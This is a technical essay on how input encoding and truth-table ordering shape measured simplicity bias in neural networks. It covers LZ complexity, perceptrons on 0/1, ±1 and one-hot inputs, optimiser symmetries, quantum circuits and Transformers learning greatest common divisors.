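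This argument rules out nearly all orderings. There are 128! ways to order 128 inputs, so specifying an arbitrary ordering takes log₂ 128! ≈ 716 bits, while the truth table it is meant to help describe takes only 128 bits. Fewer than one ordering in 2¹⁰⁰ can be described in under 616 bits.

The argument also covers sorting the inputs by output. For an arbitrary balanced function, specifying which 64 inputs come first takes about 124 bits. Adding the few bits that describe the sorted string gives roughly the 128 bits of the table, so sorting saves nothing. Parity is an exception because "inputs with an even number of ones first" is a short description, as expected for a function that a short program can compute.

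Mingard and colleagues point out that a string in numerical order needs no key to match outputs to inputs, because the output in position i, counting from 0, belongs to the input that is i in binary. Gray order does need a key, because the output in position i belongs to the input i ⊕ ⌊i/2⌋, where ⌊i/2⌋ is i shifted one place to the right and ⊕ is XOR on each bit. For example, position 2 is 010, which shifts to 001, and 010 ⊕ 001 = 011. This key adds a few symbols to a program, yet switching from numerical to Gray order lowers the LZ score of seven-bit parity from 91 to 21.

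The reply therefore holds for Kolmogorov complexity, which a simple ordering can change only slightly, but not for LZ complexity, which detects only literal repetition. In numerical order, the second half of parity's string is the first half with 0s and 1s swapped, and each half has the same structure, down to single pairs of bits. A short program can exploit this pattern, but the LZ parsing rule cannot copy a swapped block. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that non-random strings can have the maximum LZ complexity, and three-bit parity in numerical order is an example.

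Whether this undermines the evidence for simplicity bias depends on which functions change score. The simplicity-bias bound is only an upper limit on P(f), so a function that random networks rarely compute still satisfies it when its score falls. With a = 1, lowering parity's score by 70 raises its limit by a factor of 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. The 2023 preprint already contains a low-scoring function that random networks rarely compute. Its label is 1 when the last two bits agree, so its string for five bits is 1001 repeated eight times. The string parses into only four phrases, but 10⁸ random draws of a network's weights never produced the function.

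The evidence would be weaker if an ordering *raised* the scores of functions that random networks often compute. Mingard and colleagues report that random networks compute 0101…, the function that returns the last bit, far more often than the average balanced function. In a randomly chosen order, this function's string would look random and score close to the maximum, and the bound would probably have to be much looser. Mingard and colleagues therefore have good reason to exclude such orderings in their reply. Gray order changes the score much less, raising it from 21 to 28 for the last of seven bits.

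The choice among the remaining simple orderings can still greatly change an individual function's score, as parity shows. It probably has less effect on a trend over millions of sampled functions, most of which are far from parity. The effect may well be "negligible" for the overall plot of probability against complexity, but it is not negligible for some of the functions plotted.

### Measures that need no list

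A more direct check uses measures that don't involve a list of inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues compare LZ complexity with four such measures on functions from 10⁸ random draws of the weights of a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each. Three of them, entropy, formula length and the critical sample ratio, appeared earlier. The fourth, *generalisation complexity*, is the fraction of one-bit changes that change the label plus the fraction of two-bit changes that do. All four correlate with LZ complexity, and the plots of probability against complexity look similar.

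Here are these measures for the parity of seven bits and the function that returns the last bit, with formulas written as ORs of ANDs.

| Measure | Parity of seven bits | Last bit |
|---|---|---|
| LZ complexity, numerical order | 91 | 21 |
| LZ complexity, Gray order | 21 | 28 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 |
| ANDs in the shortest formula | 64 | 1 |
| Generalisation complexity | 1 | 3/7 |
| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 1 |

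The formula for parity needs a separate AND for each of the 64 inputs with an odd number of ones, because no two of those inputs differ in only one bit and so no two ANDs can merge. Parity's generalisation complexity is 1 because a one-bit change always changes the label and a two-bit change never does. A random function also scores about 1, because either change alters its label about half the time.

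Formula length and generalisation complexity both rank parity as more complex than the last bit. LZ complexity gives the same ranking when inputs are listed in numerical order and the opposite ranking in Gray order. Entropy and the critical sample ratio are the same for both functions. The agreement between measures gives some independent support for using numerical order for these functions, and better support than the argument about bits. But formula length, generalisation complexity and the critical sample ratio all depend on the input bits, so their agreement is little assurance that the ranking would hold under a different encoding.

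Another experiment shows that numerical order carries information that matters for learning. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on balanced target functions (entropy 1), using 64 training examples drawn with replacement. The error on the full set of inputs varied considerably between targets and tended to rise with both LZ complexity and generalisation complexity. If the inputs had been sorted by output, every target would have had the same LZ complexity, so the measure could not have predicted any of this variation.

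Nobody can list all possible images, so numerical order isn't useful for photographs. Mingard and colleagues instead measure networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with the critical sample ratio, which in its general form is the fraction of inputs that have a differently labelled input within a given distance. This measure doesn't require an order, but the analyst has to choose a distance between images, and that depends on how the images are encoded as numbers. They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody has compared complexity measures on popular image datasets as has been done on Boolean functions.

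### Reversing and rotating the list

Even very simple changes to a list can increase its measured complexity. *Sensitivity and Size Relationships of the Lempel–Ziv Factorization* (Shibata and Fujie, 2026) proves that reversing a string, rotating it (moving a block from the front to the back) or deleting its beginning can each multiply the number of LZ phrases by a factor that grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the string. Earlier results imply that the factor cannot grow faster than that. The result for reversal refutes a conjecture that the ratio between the phrase counts of a string and its reverse always stays below some constant.

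Valle Pérez and colleagues average the forward and backward phrase counts, so a string and its reversal get the same score. The score can still change when the string is rotated. Rotating a truth table string by half its length is equivalent to swapping 0 and 1 in the first input bit, a very mild re-encoding. The AND of three bits gives 00000001, which has two phrases forwards and three backwards and scores 7.5. Swapping 0 and 1 in the first input bit gives 00010000, which has three phrases in each direction and scores 9.

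Shibata and Fujie's theorem concerns growth with length for strings built to be bad cases, so it doesn't show how much reordering can change the count for a typical string of 128 outputs. But parity shows the same kind of growth without special construction. From three bits to seven, its count in numerical order rises by two with each added bit, from 5 to 13, while its count in Gray order stays at 3. Each added bit doubles the string's length, so the ratio between the two counts rises with the logarithm of the length.

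The number of phrases also depends on the version of the parsing rule. Shibata and Fujie define a phrase as the longest piece that has occurred before, without adding a new symbol at the end, and they count a symbol that has never occurred as a phrase of its own. Under this rule, the four strings for three-bit parity have 6, 3, 6 and 4 phrases instead of 5, 3, 4 and 3. Listing the inputs by number of ones therefore reduces the count from 5 to 4 under the 1976 rule but leaves it at 6 under Shibata and Fujie's.

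### Variable order in decision diagrams

Engineers who design and check circuits have dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s. A *binary decision diagram* represents a Boolean function as a network of nodes. A reader starts at the top node, reads the input bits one at a time in a fixed order, and uses each bit to choose between two arrows, until reaching an output of 0 or 1. Two partial readings can lead to the same node if they leave the same function of the remaining bits. The size of the diagram therefore depends on how many different functions partial readings can leave.

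Usturali, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *A Matrix Product State Representation of Boolean Functions*, develop an equivalent representation as a product of matrices, and work out its size for the function

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) OR … OR (x_(n−1) AND x_n).

Suppose the reader takes the bits in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. After each complete pair, the reader only needs to know whether any pair so far was 11. In the middle of a pair, the reader also needs the value of the bit just read, so there are never more than three cases to distinguish. The total size is 5n/2 − 2.

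If the reader takes all the odd-numbered bits before any of the even-numbered ones, no pair is complete until the second half begins, so the reader has to remember all n/2 bits of the first half. It must then distinguish 2^(n/2) cases, and the total size is 3 · 2^(n/2) + n/2 − 4.

| Number of bits | Size, pairs together | Size, odd-numbered bits first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 48 | 3,078 |
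| 40 | 98 | 3,145,744 |

Specifying an order for 40 bits takes at most log₂ 40! ≈ 159 bits. Adding these bits to the complexity, as Mingard and colleagues propose for LZ complexity, therefore accounts for almost none of the difference between 98 and three million.

Fixing the first few bits selects one block of the truth table string, and two partial readings share a node exactly when their blocks are identical. For four bits with pairs together, the string is 0001 0001 0001 1111, which has two different blocks. With the odd-numbered bits first, it is 0000 0101 0011 0111, and all four blocks differ. Repeated blocks also lower LZ complexity, even if they are not aligned in this way. The first string has four phrases, read forwards or backwards, and an LZ complexity of 16, while the second has five phrases and an LZ complexity of 20.

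Parity, by contrast, depends only on the number of ones, so reordering the bits leaves its string unchanged. A reader has to remember only whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so the diagram for seven bits has 13 nodes in every order. No order of the bits produces the Gray list. Seven bits have only 7! = 5,040 orders, while the 128 inputs can be listed in 128! ways, so a measure that is stable under every order of the bits can still change under a simple reordering of the list.

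For other functions, finding the best variable order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Usturali and colleagues compared methods on circuits that add two numbers. For 14-bit numbers, the diagram's size was 180,144 in the initial order and 355 in the best one. An exact search took 6,174 seconds to find the best order. Sifting, which moves one variable at a time to its best position while the others keep their relative order, took 0.29 seconds and reduced the size to 603. Without such a search, a diagram's size may reflect a poor choice of order more than the function itself.

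## One network given 0/1, ±1 and one-hot inputs

Reordering a list of outputs changes a function's complexity score but doesn't change the network. The reverse experiment keeps the list and the complexity measure fixed and changes the numbers the network receives for each item. The simplest network that shows the effect is the *perceptron*, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Most networks also add an adjustable constant, the *threshold term*, to the total, and the encoding matters most when this term is missing.

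### Two bits by hand

The network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0, and no threshold term. It outputs 1 if the weighted total of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. With 0/1 inputs, the totals for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, w₂, w₁ and w₁ + w₂, so 00 always gets a 0. If both weights are negative, the other three inputs also get a 0, and if both are positive, they all get a 1. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, 10 gets a 1, 01 gets a 0, and 11 gets a 1 only if w₁ is larger in size than w₂. Reversing the signs swaps the roles of w₁ and w₂, and of 10 and 01.

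With ±1 inputs, where −1 stands for the bit 0, the totals are −w₁ − w₂, −w₁ + w₂, w₁ − w₂ and w₁ + w₂. The weight that is larger in absolute value determines the sign of every total, so the perceptron outputs the bit with that weight, or the opposite of that bit if the weight is negative.

With one-hot inputs there are four weights, one for each string, and the total for a string is that string's weight, so the four outputs are independent coin flips.

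| Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0/1 inputs | ±1 inputs | One-hot inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0111 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0010 and 0100 | 1/8 each | 0 | 1/16 each |
| 0011 and 0101 | 1/8 each | 1/4 each | 1/16 each |
| 1100 and 1010 | 0 | 1/4 each | 1/16 each |
| The other eight functions | 0 | 0 | 1/16 each |

Under encoding A, labeling the mild seasons 1 gives the string 1010. A random perceptron never computes this function on 0/1 inputs, but computes it with probability 1/4 on ±1 inputs and 1/16 on one-hot inputs. Labeling the other seasons 1 instead gives 0101, which has probability 1/8 on 0/1 inputs and the same probabilities as 1010 on the other two. The probability depends on the choice of labeling only for 0/1 inputs, because the input 00 then gives a total of 0 whatever the weights are.

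### How many inputs get a 1

Let t be the number of inputs that a function maps to 1. In the two-bit example, t is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each on 0/1 inputs, and it is always 2 on ±1 inputs. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a perceptron with no threshold term on n bits with 0/1 inputs, t takes each value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The weights can come from any distribution that stays the same whichever weights change sign.

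The proof fixes the sizes of the weights, so only their signs are random. Let P be the set of positions with positive weights, and let s(S) be the sum of the sizes of the weights at the positions in a set S. If X is the set of positions where an input has a 1, the input's total is s(X ∩ P) − s(X∖P). Let X′ be the set of positions that belong to exactly one of X and P. Then s(X′) = s(P) − s(X ∩ P) + s(X∖P), which is s(P) minus the total, so the total is positive exactly when s(X′) < s(P). Each of the 2ⁿ sets is X′ for exactly one X, so t is the number of sets with a smaller sum than P.

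The number t is the rank of P among all sets of positions, ordered by s. Each set is equally likely to be P and each has its own rank, so every value of t is equally likely. For weights of sizes 3 and 1, the possible sums are 0, 1, 3 and 4. If only the larger weight is positive, then s(P) = 3, two sums are smaller, and t = 2.

On ±1 inputs, changing the sign of every entry changes the sign of the weighted sum, so exactly one of each pair of opposite inputs gets the output 1. This means t, the number of inputs with output 1, is always 2ⁿ⁻¹. For seven bits, t is always 64 on ±1 inputs, while on 0/1 inputs it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 127. The average entropy is therefore 1 on ±1 inputs and about 0.72 on 0/1 inputs.

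On 0/1 inputs, each low-entropy function is much more probable than other functions, because few functions share each extreme value of t. Only one function has t = 0, so for seven bits it gets that value's whole probability of 1/128. A perceptron without a threshold term can compute only seven functions with t = 1, so they get 1/896 each. For five bits, Mingard and colleagues sampled 10¹⁰ weight vectors and found 370 functions with t = 16, so at least 370 functions share a probability of 1/32, while the constant function gets 1/32 alone. This is a *low-entropy bias*, and the ±1 encoding removes it completely.

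### Thresholds and layers bring the encodings together

The conversion from 0/1 bits to ±1 bits replaces x by 2x − 1, and

w · (2x − 1) = 2 w · x − Σw,

where Σw is the sum of the weights. A perceptron on ±1 inputs is thus a perceptron on 0/1 inputs with doubled weights and a threshold term of −Σw. Geometrically, the inputs are the corners of a cube and the perceptron's boundary is a flat cut through it. Without a threshold term, the cut must pass through the origin, which is a corner of the 0/1 cube but the center of the ±1 cube. A cut through the center always leaves half the corners on each side.

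A network with adjustable thresholds can compute exactly the same functions with 0/1 inputs as with ±1 inputs, because the thresholds can offset the Σw term introduced by switching encodings. The encoding still affects which functions are likely when the weights are random.

A threshold term acts like the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. With two ±1 bits and a threshold term drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the weights, a perceptron can compute 14 functions, and t is no longer always 2. The two constant functions and the four functions that return a bit or its opposite have a probability of about 0.108 each, and the eight functions with t = 1 or t = 3 have about 0.044 each. Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁷ perceptrons on ±1 inputs and found that the low-entropy bias returned as they drew the threshold term from a wider distribution. If the threshold term is far larger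 than the weights, it determines the output, and the two constant functions have a probability of nearly ½ each.

Adding ReLU layers has a similar effect even without threshold terms. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between two input vectors. After a very wide layer of random ReLU units, the cosine becomes

ρ′ = (1/π)[√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ],

which is larger than ρ unless ρ = 1. Two opposite ±1 strings start at −1. The formula gives 0 after one layer, 0.32 after two and 0.49 after three. The network gives two inputs the same label with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, so opposite strings get the same label in none of the random perceptrons, in 50% of networks with one hidden layer, in 60% with two and in 66% with three.

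From this, Mingard and colleagues prove that in very wide networks without threshold terms, adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy, and lowers it if any two inputs point in different directions. They also sampled networks on seven bits with hidden layers of 64 units. As they added layers, the distribution of t on ±1 inputs quickly came to resemble the one on 0/1 inputs. They therefore regard the ±1 perceptron without a threshold as a special case. It was the only exception they found among many systems, which included a convolutional network on photographs with and without the average pixel value subtracted.

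The exception is wider for other activation functions. Tanh is odd, meaning that negating its input negates its output, so a tanh network without threshold terms gives opposite ±1 strings opposite labels at any depth. It can compute the parity of seven bits, which changes when all seven bits flip, but not the parity of eight. Mingard and colleagues argue that in deep tanh networks with large weights, every function satisfying this constraint becomes equally likely.

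The results above are for random weights. In one test, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 40 units on 32 of the 128 seven-bit inputs. Most functions appeared about as often after training as when the researchers drew random weights until the network fitted the examples. This suggests that differences in P(f) between encodings can carry over to trained networks, although the test used only 0/1 inputs.

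### When every item has its own coordinate

One-hot inputs affect training more drastically. Suppose a network receives the four seasons as one-hot vectors and is again trained only on spring and summer. The starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, and the optimiser applies the same rule to every coordinate.

Exchanging the coordinates for autumn and winter leaves the training set unchanged, because every training vector has a 0 in both places. Training therefore produces the same distribution of networks. But the exchange turns autumn's code into winter's, so the network's prediction for autumn must have the same distribution as its prediction for winter, whatever the true labels are.

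The same conclusion follows from the gradients. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, and the input for an item outside the training set is 0 throughout training. The weights for autumn and winter therefore stay at their random starting values, unless weight decay shrinks them. When the trained network receives either season, its later layers get a random vector unrelated to that season.

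If the network labels each unseen item 1 with probability p, and a fraction r of those items have the label 1, its expected accuracy on them is rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). Always guessing the more common label does at least as well. For autumn and winter, r = ½, so the expected accuracy is ½ for every p, whereas the lowest-degree rule gets both right under encoding A and both wrong under encoding B.

The network can still learn how common each label is. If 90% of the training items have the label 1, p will probably be high, and the network will do well if 90% of the unseen items also have the label 1. But nothing else about the function can help it predict unseen items, however simple the function is. For example, if the label always equals the last bit, a network trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit strings in one-hot form can't use that rule to predict the labels of the other 28.

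The same applies to networks that begin with a trainable lookup table, because looking up a row is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector. A symbol that never appears in training therefore keeps its random initial row. The same is true of an unseen number if the encoding gives each number its own symbol. The argument fails if the symbol appeared in other data used to train the network, or if a designer sets the rows in advance.

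### Which training methods have the symmetry

The argument needs a learner whose results do not depend on the order of the input coordinates. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, define the general property. A learning algorithm is *equivariant* under a group of transformations if, for every g in the group, training on the inputs g(xᵢ) and testing on g(x) gives the same distribution of predictions as training on xᵢ and testing on x. The paper lists the following cases for fully connected networks, where the condition on starting weights applies only to the first layer.

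| Change to the inputs | Optimisers | Starting weights | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the sign of some coordinates | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric distribution | Any ℓp norm |
| Reorder the coordinates | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, same distribution | Any ℓp norm |
| Rotate or reflect | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), momentum | Independent Gaussians, same variance | ℓ2 norm |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

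SGD with Gaussian starting weights is symmetric under rotations and reflections of the inputs, which include reordering the coordinates and changing their signs. A first-layer unit computes w · x, which stays the same if w and x rotate together. Each SGD step adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so rotating the inputs rotates the steps too, and the Gaussian distribution of the starting w is the same in every direction. Adam divides the step in each coordinate by a running average of the size of that coordinate's past gradients, which depends on the choice of axes.

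The one-hot argument therefore applies to fully connected networks trained with any of these optimisers, but not to convolutional networks. The order of the coordinates matters in a convolutional network because it uses the same small set of weights at many positions.

The table also shows why 0/1 and ±1 inputs differ. In a ±1 encoding, swapping the two values of a bit only changes its sign, which makes no difference to SGD or Adam under the stated conditions. In a 0/1 encoding, the same swap turns x into 1 − x, which moves the origin, and no row of the table covers that change. With 0/1 inputs, the choice of whether 1 means "pressed" or "not pressed" can therefore affect the network.

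Li and colleagues use a signed one-hot encoding as an example. Each input has d entries, all 0 except one that is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. For a learner with rotation symmetry, the prediction for x depends only on the inner products of x with the training inputs. If no training example uses x's position, these are all 0 for both x and −x, so the predictions for x and −x have the same distribution although their labels are opposite. With d/2 training examples, at least half the positions are missing, so the expected error is at least ¼. The same bound holds for Adam, because changing the sign of a missing coordinate leaves the training set the same.

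The label is just the sum of the entries, so a learner that had to give every position the same weight could find the rule from one example. Li and colleagues prove a much larger gap for inputs made of d independent Gaussian numbers, where the label says whether the squares of the first half or of the second half have the larger sum. Any learner with rotation symmetry needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a suitable convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with d. The fully connected network could represent the solution, but its training procedure does not favor the original axes over any rotated set.

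### Low-entropy bias and low-complexity bias

The symmetry also constrains the prior over functions. If a network has one-hot inputs and its starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, reordering the items leaves P(f) unchanged, so two functions with the same t have the same probability. Such a network may give higher probability to functions with few 1s or few 0s, but it gives a patterned string the same probability as a patternless one with the same number of 1s.

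This is exact for a perceptron with one-hot inputs and a threshold term b drawn from the same distribution as its weights. The output for an item is 1 if that item's weight exceeds −b. For a given b, this happens independently for each item with probability F(b), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the weights. F(b) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 128.

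This is almost the distribution of t for the perceptron on 0/1 inputs, but the two priors give individual patterns very different probabilities. The table compares them for seven bits and weights distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. For 0/1 inputs, Mingard and colleagues calculate that the function returning the last bit has probability 2⁻ⁿ/n!. For ±1 inputs, the probability is 2ⁿ⁻¹ times larger, since only the last weight needs a particular sign.

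| Inputs | Values of t | Probability of constant 0 | Probability of last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1, no threshold | 0 to 127, equally likely | 1/128 | 1/645,120 |
| ±1, no threshold | Always 64 | 0 | 1/10,080 |
| One-hot, no threshold | Mostly near 64 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| One-hot, with threshold | 0 to 128, equally likely | 1/129 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

The 0/1 perceptron has both a low-entropy bias and a *low-complexity bias*, a preference for patterned strings over others with the same t. The ±1 perceptron has only the low-complexity bias, and the one-hot perceptron with a threshold has only the low-entropy bias. The one-hot perceptron without a threshold has neither.

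A plot of probability against LZ complexity can easily confuse a bias toward functions with few 1s with a bias toward patterned functions, because a string with very few 1s is also compressible. Such functions also have short formulas. Mingard and colleagues show that a function of n bits that outputs 1 on t inputs needs at most n × min(t, 2ⁿ − t) − 1 ANDs and ORs, since a formula can list the inputs with the rarer label. A seven-bit function with three 1s needs at most 20. So the one-hot perceptron with a threshold would produce a plot in which simple functions are far more probable than complex ones, even though it does not favor patterned functions over unpatterned ones with the same number of 1s.

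The remedy is to compare functions with the same t. Mingard and colleagues did this with 10⁸ random perceptrons on seven bits in the 0/1 encoding. Among functions with t = 64, those with lower LZ complexity tended to be more probable, and the seven most probable each returned one of the input bits. The distribution of the weights affects the strength of this bias but not the distribution of t. For five bits, the function that returns the last bit is about three times as probable as the average function with t = 16 if the weights are uniform, and about ten times as probable if they are Gaussian.

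The ±1 perceptron can compute only balanced functions, and Mingard and colleagues found that the probabilities of these functions still correlate with LZ complexity. With three input bits and Gaussian weights, it can compute 14 functions. Six return a single input bit or its opposite, each with probability about 0.108. The other eight are majority votes, some with one or more bits reversed, each with probability about 0.044.

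### One-hot codes for attributes

One-hot encoding prevents generalisation when each whole item has its own coordinate, but not necessarily when each value of each attribute does. Suppose a café sells tea, coffee and juice in three sizes. A one-hot code for whole items has nine coordinates, and a network trained on eight of the prices has learned nothing about the ninth. If the code instead joins a one-hot vector for the drink to one for the size, it has six coordinates, and a large juice shares one coordinate with a small juice and another with a large tea.

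If a small tea costs 2, a large tea 4 and a small juice 4, a linear model on the six coordinates must predict a price of 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 for a large juice. This prediction is correct if the price is the sum of an amount for the drink and an amount for the size.

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) study *kernel models*, which apply a fixed transformation to the input and train only the final layer, and which approximate some neural networks. Their theory applies to any encoding in which the inner product of two codes depends only on how many attributes the items share. They prove that a kernel model's output for a new item is a sum of values, one for each attribute or combination of attributes that the item shares with some training item.

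When items have two attributes, z₁ and z₂, the model's output for a new combination can only be f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) plus a constant. The model can therefore generalise only on tasks that are sums of this kind. It can fit any other task on the training items by giving each combination its own value, but those values do not help with new combinations. With a single attribute, only the constant remains, so every unseen item gets the same output, as it does when whole items are one-hot encoded.

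One task that kernel models cannot generalise is judging whether two things belong to the same class. Suppose A and B are in one class and D and E in the other. The output should be positive for (A, B) and (D, E) and negative for (A, E) and (D, B). But if all four pairs are new, the outputs for (A, B) and (D, E) add up to f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁(D) + f₂(E), and so do the outputs for (A, E) and (D, B), so this sum would have to be both positive and negative. The mild seasons under encoding B have the same structure, since their label depends on whether two bits agree.

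In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks with three attributes, a context attribute determines which of the other two decides the label. The model can in principle label new pairs of features correctly by combining the values it has learned for context and first feature with those for context and second feature. It may still fail in practice, either because part of what it learns attaches to the particular training combinations instead of their parts, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call *memorization leak*, or because it relies on an accidental correlation in the training set. They found the behavior that the theory predicts in convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers on the kinds of tasks that kernel models can solve.

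A bit is an attribute with two values. The inner product of two ±1 strings is the number of matching bits minus the number of differing bits, so it depends only on how many match, as the theory requires. The inner product of two 0/1 strings counts only the positions where both have a 1. For example, 00 and 11 each match themselves in every bit, but the inner product of 00 with itself is 0, while the inner product of 11 with itself is 2.

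A one-hot code for each bit, with one coordinate for 0 and another for 1, also meets the requirement. For a perceptron with Gaussian weights, this code is equivalent to ±1 inputs plus an independent threshold term, whose standard deviation is √n times that of the weights on the ±1 inputs. The 0/1 encoding is equivalent to ±1 inputs plus a threshold term with the same relative standard deviation, but the weights determine that term's value.

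### Four encodings for a quantum circuit

A *quantum neural network* is a quantum circuit with adjustable parameters. In *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, Pointing (2024) tested the same kind of circuit with four input encodings. The state of m qubits is a vector of 2ᵐ numbers, the amplitudes, whose squared sizes add up to 1. An encoding turns a string of bits into such a vector, which the circuit then multiplies by a matrix that depends on the parameters. The output is 1 if the average measurement of one extra qubit, the readout, is negative, and 0 otherwise.

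| Encoding | Vector for a string of bits | Bias that Pointing reports | Three-bit functions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A single 1 in the string's own position | None | All 256 |
| ZZ feature map | Bits set the angles of rotations, singly and in pairs | Low entropy, and parity | All 256 |
| Random ReLU | Basis vector times a random matrix, with negative entries set to 0 and the result rescaled | Low entropy | All 256 |
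| Amplitude | The bits themselves, rescaled | Low LZ complexity | 126 of 128, without parity |

Basis encoding gives each string its own coordinate, so it is a one-hot encoding of whole items. Pointing tries to prove that a fully expressive circuit, one that can compute every Boolean function, has no bias in this encoding. The proof averages the circuit's final state over all parameter settings and finds that, for any one input, every measurement result is equally likely. This does not rule out bias, because it concerns only one input at a time. A learner that always computed constant 0 or constant 1, with probability ½ each, would pass the same test despite being heavily biased. The calculation also gives the same average for any input state, including the states of encodings that do produce a bias.

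The conclusion still holds, for a different reason, for the circuit that Pointing uses. The circuit has one adjustable gate for each string u, and that gate acts on the readout qubit only if the input has a 1 wherever u does. When the inputs are taken in order of their number of 1s, each input adds one gate that acted on no earlier input. Setting that gate at random makes the output 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the other gates do. The outputs are therefore independent coin flips, as they are for the one-hot perceptron without a threshold.

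The experiments are consistent with this, although they are too small to detect a weak bias. Pointing drew 10⁵ random parameter settings for five-bit strings, on which there are 2³² ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ possible functions. With no bias, nearly every draw would give a different function, and the plot of probability against LZ complexity was flat. But a function 1,000 times as probable as the average would have only about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample.

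The plots for the other three encodings all slope downwards, which looks like a preference for simple functions. Pointing then separated entropy from complexity, measuring entropy by the smaller of the number of 0s and the number of 1s in the 32 outputs. With amplitude encoding, the circuit produced functions with low LZ complexity and high entropy. With the ZZ feature map and the random ReLU transform, it produced low-complexity functions only when their entropy was also low.

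The symmetry argument predicts this result for the random ReLU transform. The transform starts from one-hot vectors, so if reordering the random matrix's columns doesn't change its distribution, reordering the strings doesn't change the prior, and there can be no low-complexity bias. There can still be a low-entropy bias, because setting negative entries to 0 leaves vectors that all point in broadly similar directions. The same effect raises the cosine between unrelated inputs from 0 to 0.32 in a ReLU layer.

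Pointing also tested generalisation by fixing a target function, training on 16 of the 32 inputs, and drawing 10⁵ random parameter settings, keeping those that fitted all 16. With basis encoding, the error on the other inputs was about 0.5 for every target. With amplitude encoding, the error rose with the target's LZ complexity but had no clear relation to its entropy. The ZZ feature map failed on some targets of fairly low complexity because their entropy was high. It generalised well on parity, which scores high on both measures, because its designers chose it to favour parity. The errors are rough estimates, since a circuit that guesses at random fits 16 labels once in 65,536 tries, so with basis encoding each target had only one or two successful settings on average.

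Amplitude encoding has the opposite weakness. It has no code for 000, because a state cannot have all its amplitudes equal to 0, and it cannot express the parity of the remaining seven strings. Pointing established this with a program that checks whether a set of constraints has a solution, but it also follows by hand. For an input x, the average measurement has the sign of

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₃x₁x₃ + b₂₃x₂x₃,

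where the parameters determine the coefficients. Parity requires a₁, a₂ and a₃ to be negative, and the values for 110, 101 and 011 to be at least 0. Adding these three values gives twice the sum of the a's plus the sum of the b's. The value for 111 is this total minus the sum of the a's, so it must be positive, but parity requires it to be negative. Any parity of more than three bits fails too, since fixing the other bits at 0 gives the three-bit case. For four bits, Pointing found at least 5,612 functions that the circuit cannot express.

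The bias of classical networks towards simple functions depends on the input encoding, as it does for quantum networks. With one-hot codes for whole strings, a classical network would lose this bias. Pointing's conclusion that the bias is inherent in classical networks but depends on the encoding in quantum ones is therefore misleading. A classical network on ordinary bits is comparable to a quantum circuit whose encoding preserves the similarity between strings, not to one with basis encoding. Pointing also concludes that quantum networks seem to face a trade-off between good bias and expressive power, but this does not extend to classical networks. One hidden layer of 64 ReLU units with threshold terms can compute every function of seven bits, as Mingard and colleagues show, and random networks of that kind on 0/1 inputs still favor simple functions.

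## Arithmetic with numbers written as tokens or as digits

Standard ways to encode a number include giving it its own token, which amounts to a one-hot code, and writing it as a sequence of digits with one token per digit. Using digits requires choosing a base, and changing the base changes the encoding. For example, 160 is 10100000 in base 2, while in base 30 it has two digits, 5 and 10.

### Greatest common divisors

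The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small Transformers to compute it for pairs of numbers drawn uniformly between 1 and a million. Each network read the numbers and wrote the answer as digits in one fixed base. Training used new random pairs throughout, so a network could not succeed by memorising them. The best of six runs reached 61.8% accuracy in base 11 and 96.8% in base 420.

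The base-11 result is worse than it looks because a network that always answers 1 is right 60.8% of the time. The GCD of two random numbers is k with probability about 6/(π²k²), which gives 60.8% for k = 1.

Three rules describe nearly all the predictions:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
2. The GCDs that the network gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10 they include 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, and in base 11 they are only 1 and 11.
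3. For any other GCD, the answer is the largest correctly predicted GCD that divides it. In base 10, a pair with GCD 15 gets the answer 5, and a pair with GCD 7 gets the answer 1.

In base 2, a network can predict the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers by counting the zeros at the end of each and raising 2 to the smaller count. For 8 and 12, written 1000 and 1100, the smaller count is two, so the network answers 2² = 4, which is correct. For 7 and 14, written 111 and 1110, the smaller count is zero, so it answers 2⁰ = 1, but the GCD is 7. In base 7, the same method uses powers of 7 and gets the second pair right and the first pair wrong. It answers 7 for 7 and 14, written 10 and 20, and 1 for 8 and 12, written 11 and 15.

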